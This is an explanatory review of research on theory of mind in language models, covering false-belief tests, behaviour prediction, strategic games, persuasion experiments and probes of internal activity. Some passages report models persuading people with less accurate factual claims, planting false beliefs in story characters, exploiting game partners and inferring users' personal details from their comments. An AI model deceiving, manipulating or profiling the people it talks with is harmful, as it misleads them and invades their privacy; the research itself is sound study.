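
Purchases and government records show what people did, but rarely what they believed when they did it. In a short story, the writer can decide who saw what. Psychologists have used such stories since the 1980s to find out when children learn that other people can be mistaken, and researchers now give them to language models.

### The false-belief task

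In the best-known story, Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back?

Sally will look in the basket, because she left the marble there and didn't see Anne move it. A child who answers from her own knowledge will say "the box", where the marble is now. To answer correctly, the child has to keep the marble's real location separate from where Sally thinks it is. Most children start to manage this at about four. If Sally had watched Anne move the marble, her belief would match reality, and the child could answer correctly without thinking about Sally.

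A false-belief story is a poor test on its own, because a child who always names the marble's starting place would also answer "the basket". Researchers therefore pair false-belief stories with true-belief ones, in which Sally sees the move and the right answer is the box. A child who always names the starting place would get every false-belief story right and every true-belief story wrong.

Some models have come fairly close to this pattern, according to benchmark figures in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026). OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview would look perfect on the false-belief questions alone, where it scored 100%, but it got only 36% of the true-belief questions right. GPT-4o leaned the other way, with 38.5% on false-belief questions and 80.5% on true-belief ones, as if the characters knew whatever the story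 had told the reader.

### Early passes and small alterations

For *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), Michal Kosinski had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write 40 new false-belief tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology* (2026) reports that the older GPT-3.5 scored 93%, the level of a nine-year-old, but puts GPT-4 at the level of a six- or seven-year-old. These two results probably come from different versions of the test, since GPT-4 was almost certainly no weaker than GPT-3.5.

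Tomer Ullman had already challenged early claims of this kind in 2023. In one standard story, somebody finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. Ullman changed details so that the person would no longer hold the false belief, for example by making the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 often answered the original story correctly but gave the same answer to the altered one, where it was wrong. A model that recognised a famous story and repeated its usual ending would make the same mistake.

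Strachan and colleagues (2024) then gave people and models a wider set of tests, which Cuzzolin describes as covering false beliefs, indirect requests, irony and social blunders. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and outperformed them on irony and other non-literal remarks. These results don't answer Ullman's objection, because GPT-3.5 had also passed standard false-belief stories.

### Newer models on new stories

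Ullman published his altered stories, so newer models may have seen them in training. De Haan and colleagues therefore wrote 14 new stories with the same kinds of alteration and gave them to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini.

The models got most of the 14 stories right. On ten of them, Claude earned all ten points when it could reason before answering and seven when it couldn't. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. Without reasoning first, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys. The researchers conclude that reasoning mainly helps models find answers they could already reach, though 14 stories are too few to measure how much it helps.

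No model fully solved any of the other four stories, though GPT-5 got partial credit on two. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it to a suitcase and leaves. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues count this as wrong because the flower is in plain sight and Adu will see it as soon as he comes in. They suggest that the models can't picture the scene. But a person might well glance at the chest first, so it would help to know how people answer before treating this as a failure to understand Adu.

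In another experiment, published in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each container. People who know where an object really is tend to overestimate the chance that somebody else will look there, a bias that psychologists call the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 showed no sign of it, giving a probability of about 100% to the container where the character believed the object was and about 0% to the true location. GPT-4o was much less consistent. GPT-5's answer is logically correct but overconfident as a forecast, since real people sometimes forget where they left things.

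The newest models have more trouble with beliefs about beliefs. Suppose Maria and Dan put the umbrella in the hall, Dan leaves, and Maria moves it to the car. Maria thinks that Dan thinks it is still in the hall. Working this out requires both the earlier scene, which determines what Maria thinks Dan believes, and the move, which determines what Maria herself believes. If Dan had stayed and helped her move it, that one event would determine both beliefs. A question about what Maria thinks Dan thinks would sound just as complicated, but anyone could answer it correctly by naming the umbrella's real location.

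Many published tests have this flaw. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, checked a benchmark whose hardest questions have four layers of belief (what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks). Only 2.5% of those questions needed a separate event for each layer. The researchers then wrote 1,000 questions that all do, and had four recent models answer them in their own words without extended reasoning. The average covers GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

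| Layers of belief | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 33.0% | 44.6% |
| 3 | 58.5% | 42.5% | 43.6% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 36.0% | 21.5% | 21.9% |

People found these questions hard too. In a small pilot, they answered only 6.7% of the four-layer questions correctly, though they couldn't reread the stories, whereas the models had access to the text. A low score at four layers therefore doesn't show that a model lacks an ability most people have. The scores at one and two layers matter more for predicting everyday behaviour, because people often act on what they think somebody else believes but rarely need to reason through four layers of belief.

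The models seem to pick up more information from each story than their answers suggest. When GPT-6 Sol reasoned step by step about the narrative versions, it got 42% of the four-layer questions and 44% of the five-layer questions right. Its scores rose to 76% and 90% when it wrote a record of who knew about each event and an ordinary computer program worked out the answers from that record. GPT-6 Sol could usually extract who knew what, but often failed to combine the facts.

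### What Mary knows and what she will do

A model that can say what someone believes (explicit theory of mind) may still fail to use that belief to predict what they will do (applied theory of mind).

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, test both with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story doesn't say what Mary sees or thinks. A reader has to work out that nobody can see through the can. Each story comes with three questions, and guessing would get half of the answers right:

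| Question | Right answer | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Mary aware of the mould? | No | 95.6% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 97.3% | 98.5% |
| Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? | Pay | 49.5% | 67.0% | 84.1% | 73.8% | 64.4% |
| She paid. Was that reasonable? | Yes | 15.3% | 24.9% | 59.5% | 65.8% | 40.0% |

All five models almost always recognised that the character didn't know, yet they often predicted that she would act as if she did. This gap didn't steadily shrink as models improved. GPT-5, the newest of the 21 models that Gu and colleagues tested, predicted behaviour no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and much worse than o1-preview.

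The scores far below 50% can't come from guessing. GPT-4o called an innocent purchase unreasonable about 85% of the time, so it must have been judging Mary by what the reader knows. In another story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. When asked to think step by step about what the neighbour will do, GPT-4o reasoned that he would keep a safe distance "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, although nothing in the story would make him suspect one.

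This test also has a weakness, because every story is about somebody who lacks the key fact. The right answers are always that she doesn't know, that she will act normally, and that doing so was reasonable. A model that tended to answer that people are unaware of hidden facts, and that buying mouldy food is a bad idea, would score much as GPT-4o did without linking the two. It would also answer that Mary was unaware even if the can were transparent. The near-perfect scores on the first question may overstate how well the models track what people know, as o1-preview's perfect false-belief score did.

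Models may also answer as if the mould will affect the plot because such details do in most stories. But people could make the same mistake, and Gu and colleagues report that people answered the three kinds of question more consistently than the models did.

The gap also depends on the topic. Predictions were much better for stories about healthcare products, perhaps because developers train models to be careful about health.

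### Missing ability or unused ability

The gap may exist because a model can't predict Mary's behaviour from her ignorance, or because it can but does so only when something in the prompt brings out that ability. Researchers have tried to find out which by giving models help.

Gu and colleagues first asked each model whether Mary was aware of the mould, then included that question and the model's answer in the prompts for the behaviour and judgment questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 49.5% to 82.8% on behaviour but reached only 42.2% on judgment. Asking the models to think step by step helped less, and a general instruction to consider everybody's mental state made little difference.

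In October 2026, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, studied three open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B on the same stories:

| Help given to the model | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| A reminder of what the character knows | 63.2% | |
| A solved example from a similar story | 66.0% | 14.0% |
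| A reminder and brief extra training on a solved example | 69.7% | |

With no help, the model identified what characters knew 99.4% of the time. (In Gu and colleagues' tests, the same model scored 88.1% on awareness, 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgment. The two teams may have scored the answers differently, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact size of the gap.)

These gains are good evidence that a model's ordinary answers understate what it can do, but they don't show that it had the full ability all along. Mary's ignorance is one of many facts a reader could consider about her, and the prompt points to it as one that matters. Choosing the relevant fact is a large part of predicting people, so a model that succeeds only with this prompt has shown only part of the ability.

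A reminder that Mary is unaware of the mould may also let the model use a cruder method, which is to reject the option that mentions mould. Solved examples have a similar problem, because the right answers in these stories follow a fixed pattern that the model could copy. Llama's results with a solved example look more like copying than understanding, because its judgments got worse, and a better grasp of Mary's ignorance should have improved those too.

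Proving that an ability is missing is just as hard, because a different prompt might have brought it out. The best evidence for a missing ability comes from a harder test called DynToM, in which characters' mental states change over several scenes. Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table of the characters' correct mental states and still got accuracies of only 14.5% to 42.2%, on questions with seven or eight options. These models couldn't reliably use the information they were given. The study didn't test larger models, which might do better.

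A more decisive experiment would include stories in which Mary can see the mould through a clear lid, with reminders that she knows about it. A model that takes her knowledge into account should then predict that she will report the mould, whereas one that has learned to reject the alarming option will still predict that she will pay. Examining the network's internal activity could also help distinguish the two.

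For someone who wants to predict people, a model's score without help often matters more than the explanation for it. A shop manager who asks a model what customers will do about a hidden defect probably won't first ask it whether they know about the defect. But if a simple reminder fixes the problem, it's easy to add one to every prompt.

### Predicting an opponent's next move

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of several models in two games where players have to predict what an opponent will do and act on that prediction. Mentalization is another word for theory of mind, and the study covers both inferring what an opponent is thinking and using that inference to make choices.

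In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses between working and shirking, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Working pays off if the employer inspects, and shirking pays off if not. The employer was an algorithm that adapted to the player over 150 rounds. Some models simply chose a move each round. Others first had to predict what the employer would do, and their move followed from the prediction:

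| Model | Average payoff, choosing directly | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No better than chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |

GPT-5 averaged 26.6 without having to predict first, about the same as people.

All three models in the table earned much more when they predicted first, but only GPT-4.1 predicted well, so the higher earnings alone don't show that a model had an unused ability to predict. When DeepSeek chose directly, it worked in just 1.4% of rounds, which made it easy for the employer to exploit. When it predicted first, it worked in about 40%. It probably earned more because it had become less predictable, even though it couldn't tell what the employer would do. Across all the groups, including people, those that switched moves more often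 also tended to earn more.

Asking a model for a prediction can improve its behaviour even when the prediction is useless, so better results after a reminder about somebody's mind don't prove that the model has understood that mind.

In the second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors with letters in place of the usual names, GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three opponents. These were algorithms that differed in how many steps ahead they reasoned about the player. As the opponents became more sophisticated, GPT-5's scores rose while people's fell slightly. Statistical models fitted to GPT-5's choices also suggested that it adjusted its depth of reasoning to each opponent.

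This is strong evidence that GPT-5 can predict a strategic opponent and act on the prediction. It's weaker evidence that GPT-5 can predict people, because the opponents were algorithms with fixed rules, which a system good at finding patterns could learn without any idea of a person's aims. The human participants believed they were playing against a person and had only three seconds to choose each move in this game.

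In the inspection game, the formula that best described both people and GPT-5 included an estimate of how the player's own moves would influence the employer, but it captured only part of how GPT-5 played. When the researchers simulated GPT-5 with that formula, the simulation chose to work about as often as GPT-5 did, but it switched moves in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5.

### Forecasting how a conversation will go

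*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations in which people receive counselling or emotional support, or someone tries to persuade them to give to charity. In one task, a model reads part of a conversation and chooses the best of four descriptions of what a speaker believes, wants, intends, feels or knows, or how much the speaker trusts the other person. In another, it sees a summary of the speaker's mental state instead of the conversation and picks which of four continuations came next.

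Most of the 14 models did well at identifying mental states but very badly at picking the right continuation. GPT-5 identified mental states correctly 93% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of conversation, but picked the right continuation only 15% to 17% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, scoring 98% to 99% on mental states and 80% to 87% on continuations.

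This looks like the gap in the Pringles story, but it has other possible causes. Scores well below chance mean that something drew the models to the wrong options. GPT-4o wrote those options, so they may have sounded more natural to a language model than the real conversation did. The same problem affected the questions about social media users' thoughts and actions in the HumanLLM study. When Yadav and colleagues replaced the wrong options with passages from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's accuracy on the counselling conversations rose from 15% to 95%. They see this as proof that the original options removed an easy shortcut. The result does show that GPT-5 can use the summary to recognise a suitable topic, but not which feature of the original options misled it.

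Several continuations may also fit the same mental state. A client who distrusts her counsellor might argue, change the subject or say nothing. The human checkers often disagreed about which continuation fitted, and the researchers kept only 54% of the forecasting questions. On 20 of the questions they kept, a professional counsellor got every answer right, while an expert in analysing such conversations and Gemini 3 Pro each got 16. This suggests that experts, at least, can answer the questions, but 20 questions and two people are too few for a precise comparison.

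Yadav and colleagues ran two further tests to check whether Gemini was reasoning from the mental states. They changed the summaries so that none of the continuations fitted, and added "none of the above" as an option. Gemini chose it 80% to 95% of the time. But Mistral 24B, which had answered only 5% to 8% of the original questions correctly, chose "none of the above" 97% to 99% of the time. A model can therefore pass this test without being able to forecast conversations.

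They also gave Mistral 24B Gemini's written reasoning, with direct references to the answer letters masked. Mistral's accuracy on the counselling conversations rose from 6% to 60%, while GPT-5's reasoning raised it only to 7%. Gemini's reasoning clearly helped, but it included explanations of why particular options were wrong, so Mistral may have found the answer by elimination. The result would be more convincing if Gemini's reasoning about one conversation helped Mistral do better on another.

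## Anticipating people in games and conversation

In the Pringles story, Mary does the same thing whatever a model predicts about her. In a game or a live conversation, a system's moves affect what the other person does next. The system has to revise its prediction as it sees what they do, and choose moves that suit the prediction. A system that predicts badly can play exactly the same way as one that predicts well but ignores its prediction.

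### A partner who takes turns

Suppose Maria and Dan want to spend their evenings together, but she prefers football and he prefers ballet. Each evening they choose separately. If both choose football, she gets 10 points and he gets 7. If both choose ballet, she gets 7 and he gets 10. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Economists call this game the Battle of the Sexes. Dan takes turns, starting with football:

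| Evening | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan's choice | Football | Ballet | Football | Ballet | Football | Ballet | |
| Maria's points if she always picks football | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Maria's points if she follows his pattern | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 51 |

By the fourth evening, Maria can probably describe Dan's pattern, but this earns her nothing unless she goes to the ballet on the right evenings. Sticking to football can make sense if Dan might eventually give in, because she could then get 10 points every evening. But if he never does, she loses 7 points every other evening.

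In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of this game in Maria's position. GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time, so it matched an alternating partner in only half the rounds. It didn't use the partner's pattern to choose its own moves, even though it could predict that pattern. When the researchers also asked it for the partner's next move, it answered correctly from the fifth round on, and from the third round when it was observing a game between two other players.

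When GPT-4 had to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it started alternating from the fifth round. It must have used its predictions, because choosing at random would match an alternating partner half the time, which is no better than always choosing football. Useless predictions therefore can't explain the improvement here, though they seemed to help in the inspection game by making a model harder to exploit.

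The method also helped with real people. Akata and colleagues had 195 participants play against GPT-4, without telling them whether their opponent was a person or a machine. In the Battle of the Sexes, participants coordinated with GPT-4 more often and scored higher when it predicted their move before choosing its own. Across the two games they played, they were also more likely to think this version was human.

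The other game was the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players get 8 points each if both cooperate and 5 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10 and leaves the other with nothing. After a partner defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 may still have noticed the partner's change of behaviour. When Akata and colleagues told it in advance what this partner would do, it defected in every round, which earns the most points. A player can predict someone well and use the prediction to exploit them, so a low rate of cooperation isn't evidence of poor social understanding.

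### Copying how people play

Researchers also have models play games in order to simulate people. A model can reproduce the share of people who cooperate without being able to predict what a particular opponent will do next. (Centaur raised a similar problem when it imitated people's guesses about other players.)

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models on 121 games that more than 500 people had played at a festival in Barcelona. In each game, two strangers each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and the payoffs varied between games. Llama's cooperation rates had a correlation of 0.89 with people's and 0.78 with the Nash equilibrium. Qwen's were closer to the equilibrium (0.93) than to people's (0.79). The researchers call their set-up a digital twin, though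 it reproduces the experiment rather than individual people.

Llama's choices were almost random when it answered with a single letter. They resembled people's only after the researchers had it reason step by step and used a second model to discard answers with errors. The researchers also rewrote the instructions several times, and since the human results were already public, some of the close match may come from this tuning. They have preregistered a test on games that nobody has played, where a close match would be more convincing.

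The Nash equilibrium is also a weak baseline. The original experimenters had sorted their players into types with simple rules. For example, 30% were "envious" and cooperated only if doing so couldn't leave them with less than the other player, while 17% always cooperated. A mixture of these rules might predict people's choices as well as Llama did.

Models copy people less well in later rounds of a game. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared open models with published human results. In one game, four players repeatedly decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot. People typically start with about half and give less as the game goes on. Eight of eleven models came close to people's contributions in the first round, but none matched them by the end. The models may have learned how people open a game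 but not how they respond to each other. Some results also depended on irrelevant details. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, reversing the order in which the two actions were listed lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points.

Models' errors often go in the same direction. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people whose partners kept changing cooperated 28.5% of the time over 100 rounds, while several open models cooperated more than 80% of the time. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies of strategic games and finds that models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to the Nash equilibrium than people.

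In a beauty-contest game, each player picks a number, and the winner is whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. In one study, people picked lower numbers against language models than against other people. So a system that has learned perfectly how people treat each other could still mispredict how they will treat it.

Bargaining games are a simple test of whether a player anticipates the other's response. In the Dictator Game, one player divides some money and the other has to accept. In the Ultimatum Game, the other can refuse, and then neither gets anything. A player who expects stingy offers to be refused should therefore offer more in the Ultimatum Game. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) found that only five of ten leading models did so. But four of the ten were consistently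 more generous than people, and a player who already gives away half has no need to offer more. A model may therefore fail this test because it is generous rather than because it lacks foresight.

### Chess and Diplomacy

Some earlier game-playing systems were designed to predict human behaviour. Most chess programs look for the best move, but Maia, described in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020), looks for the move a person would make. The researchers trained nine versions on millions of online games, each on players of a different strength. Maia predicted about half of people's moves correctly, more than conventional programs did even when weakened. Each version was most accurate for players near the level it was trained on.

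Maia had to learn which mistakes tempt beginners and which tempt good club players. This is real knowledge of people, though mostly of groups. Predicting these mistakes shows little about whether Maia can track false beliefs like Sally's in the Sally and Anne story, because both chess players can see the whole board.

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, then write down their moves in secret and reveal them all at once. Players are free to break their promises. Meta's Cicero, described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022), started each turn by predicting everyone's moves from the board and the conversations so far. A planning program then calculated how the players might respond to each other, without straying too far from moves that people would plausibly make. Cicero used the results to choose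 its own moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. New messages could change both the predictions and the plan.

Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy in an online league and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than once. It used its predictions directly to choose its moves, so it couldn't describe a pattern and then ignore it as GPT-4 did. But winning at Diplomacy doesn't require understanding people equally well in every respect. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen more games (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024) and found that Cicero beat people mainly through strategy and was much weaker at persuasion and deception.

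### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are broken because they assume that a model will act on what it predicts. They call the ability to predict others' behaviour literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to that behaviour functional theory of mind. The gap between explicit and applied theory of mind comes before the gap between predicting and adapting, because it lies between knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do.

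Riemer and colleagues measure functional theory of mind by regret:

regret = the sum, over all rounds, of (reward from the best possible play − reward received)

Suppose a partner plays Rock 100 times in a row, and a win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Always playing Paper earns 1 point per round. Somebody who mixes the three moves evenly averages 0, so their regret is 1 point per round. The researchers tested models against partners who always made the same move:

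| Player | Predictions correct | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

In Rock, Paper, Scissors, Llama-2 usually predicted its opponent's next move correctly but played almost as badly as somebody choosing at random. Mixing the moves evenly is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent, but not against one who has already played Rock fifty times. The newer Llama-3 70B still had a regret (the shortfall from the best possible score) of 0.24 when Riemer and colleagues told it the opponent's next move, so bad prediction can't explain that shortfall.

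The reasoning model showed the opposite pattern, playing almost perfectly but doing much worse when asked for a prediction. A low prediction score can therefore understate what a model can use in play. However, the reasoning model played less well in rock-paper-scissors against a partner whose moves depended on the model's moves, where its regret rose to 0.91.

The simple learning program tracks which moves follow which and which ones succeed. It did better than nearly all the language models, although it represents nothing about anyone's mind. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define theory of mind by what it achieves rather than by how it works. Their measure is useful to anyone who wants an assistant that adapts to people. Its results are better evidence about social understanding when the partner's behaviour depends on what the partner knows, as it does in some newer tests.

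### Choosing the same word

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, use Schelling points, which are choices that people can expect each other to make without communicating. Two friends who lose each other at a station might both go to the big clock, for instance. In the study, two players, each with a profession, have to pick the same word from a list of four. Suppose that Maria is a nurse, her partner is a pilot, and the words are "syringe", "cockpit", "uniform" and "house":

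| What the players know | Best choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | Uniform | It fits both jobs |
| Only Maria knows the other's job | Cockpit | The pilot has no reason to think of nurses |
| Neither knows the other's job | House | It is a common word that favours neither job |

Both players also know who knows what. In the second case, Maria has to ignore her own job and the link between the two jobs, because her partner can't be thinking of either. The pilot has to expect her to do this.

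Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two cases. In the second, most of the other 13 models did so only about 20% to 30% of the time. That is poor, though better than random guessing, which would put both players on the expected word 6% of the time. In the third case, nearly all the models failed unless the prompt told them to consider the other player's knowledge, and even Gemini had difficulty. When the models failed, they often acted as if the other player shared their private knowledge.

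The expected answer isn't the only sensible one. Two players who both choose the first word in alphabetical order will always match, though Rocca and colleagues would usually count this as an accident. Each model also played with a copy of itself, and copies may share habits that help them coordinate, so the results don't show how well a model would coordinate with a person.

### Changing what somebody believes

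Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reverse the Sally and Anne story in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. They tell a model what a character should end up believing, and the model has to create that belief by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. To make Sally think the marble is in the basket when it's in the box, a model could put it in the basket while she watches, send her out and then move it to the box.

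GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, though its success varied more with the setting, such as a hotel or a military base. The comparison isn't exact, because people used a click-and-drag screen rather than text commands. Most models found it harder to create a false belief than to answer questions about one. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, which suggests that the gap between these abilities can close. However, the characters go only where the model sends them and believe whatever they see, whereas real people get suspicious when somebody keeps asking them to leave the room.

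People also differ in how they respond to evidence. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, describe these differences with equations from psychology and economics. One equation concerns the odds that somebody gives to a claim, such as a defendant's guilt:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the defendant were guilty than if he were innocent. When α and β both equal 1, the juror follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 25% chance of guilt, which is odds of 1 to 3, and then hears testimony with a strength of 6. If the juror follows Bayes' rule, the odds become 2 to 1, a 67% chance of guilt. If the juror underreacts to evidence, with β = 0.5, the chance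 rises to 45%. A prosecutor who expects the juror to follow Bayes' rule may therefore stop presenting evidence too early to convince one who underreacts.

Cheng and colleagues built persuasion games from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, with language models playing the court. When prompted, large models could follow equations for updating beliefs, while small models needed training to do so. Small models trained to persuade a variety of simulated listeners changed listeners' beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than small models trained only on Bayesian listeners. Knowing that listeners differ seems to help a persuader, but all the listeners were models, and nobody has shown that the gain carries over to real jurors.

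### Whether persuasion comes from knowing the listener

Language models can certainly persuade real people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in Britain rate their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a person or an AI system, and rate it again. The shifts below are relative to people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated:

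| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics and researched them in advance, and they could win up to £1,000. Their coaching involved practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

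Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage over the coached debaters came from supplying a lot of information quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of about that length and speed, its lead disappeared. The result would have been impressive evidence of social modelling if the AI had won by reading each listener better.

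The limit doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of information, because a longer reply also leaves more room to answer a listener's particular objections. The slower AI still matched some of the world's best debaters, and its effect was about twice what random members of the public had achieved in the earlier study. So quantity explains why the faster AI beat the experts, but not why the slower one matched them. It may have known more relevant facts, or been better than most people at choosing which ones to use.

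Earlier studies tested tailoring more directly. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) gave GPT-4 facts about more than 8,000 people. The messages it wrote for them were persuasive, but not significantly more so than untailored messages. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations with nearly 77,000 people. Personalising the conversation added less than one point on average, while prompting or training a model for persuasion mattered much more. The most persuasive versions tended to make the most factual claims, and those claims were also less accurate.

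Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seem to disagree. In debates involving 900 people, GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human opponents when it had personal information about the person it was debating, but not when it had none. However, both results compare GPT-4 with people, and neither directly compares GPT-4 with and without that information. The other studies were also much larger, so they are better evidence about how much tailoring adds on average, though tailoring may work better in some debates than others.

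All these studies tailored messages to facts such as age and politics. Models learned little about individuals from such facts in the survey studies either. A model can learn more from a conversation, because the listener says what they think. *The levers of political persuasion* found that conversations changed views 40% to 50% more than a single written message did. Some of that gain may come from responding to the person, but the conversations also contained more information. A cleaner experiment would compare an AI that reads the listener's replies with one that sends equally long, equally factual messages without reading them.

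For now, success at persuasion mainly shows that a model has learned what tends to change people's minds, the same kind of knowledge GPT-4 needed to forecast the results of survey experiments. It is much weaker evidence that the model has inferred what a particular listener believes.

### What assistants can tell about their users

An assistant can also use a conversation to work out who it is talking to. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) had models guess Reddit users' personal details, such as age, home town and income, from their comments. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. But the researchers relied mostly on human readers for the correct answers, and scored the models on details those readers felt reasonably sure about. The figure therefore shows that GPT-4 picks up clues about as well as a careful reader, not that it can work out 85% of the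 personal details of all users.

Personality is harder to infer. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had people talk to a GPT-4 chatbot and compared its ratings of them with their answers to a personality questionnaire. The average correlation across people was 0.44 when the chatbot steered the conversation towards revealing topics, but only 0.22 when it aimed for a more natural chat. A correlation of 0.22 corresponds to about 5% of the variation between people. Ordinary requests for help, such as with a spreadsheet, probably reveal even less about personality.

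For most assistants, knowing what a person needs matters more than knowing their traits. An assistant that correctly guesses a user's age from a few messages can still book the wrong hotel if it doesn't ask what the trip is for. *UserBench* (Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants with simulated users who began with a vague request, such as for help planning a trip, and revealed their preferences gradually. Even the best models uncovered fewer than 30% of those preferences by asking. Simulated users may be less forthcoming than real ones, and newer models may ask better questions.

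## What is represented inside the models

An assistant that suggests hostels to a student may have inferred that she has little money, or it may just be continuing from a word in her message. Its reply looks the same either way, but if the model is open, researchers can examine and change the numbers it computes to produce the reply.

### Probes and interventions

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of thousands of numbers for every word, and these numbers are the network's activity.

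A probe is a simple formula for reading a fact from a model's internal activity. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model tracks where Maria thinks her umbrella is. They write a thousand versions of a story in which her husband moves it from the hall to the car, half with her watching and half with her asleep. They run the model on each story, save its activity at the last word, and look for a weighted sum of that activity that is high when she thinks the umbrella is in the hall and low when she thinks it is in the car. Then they test the formula on new stories.

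A probe that is right 95% of the time shows that the model's internal activity contains information about Maria's belief, but not that the model uses it. In these stories, her belief is false whenever she is asleep, so the probe may only be detecting the word "asleep". It could work just as well on a model that always predicts she will go to the car.

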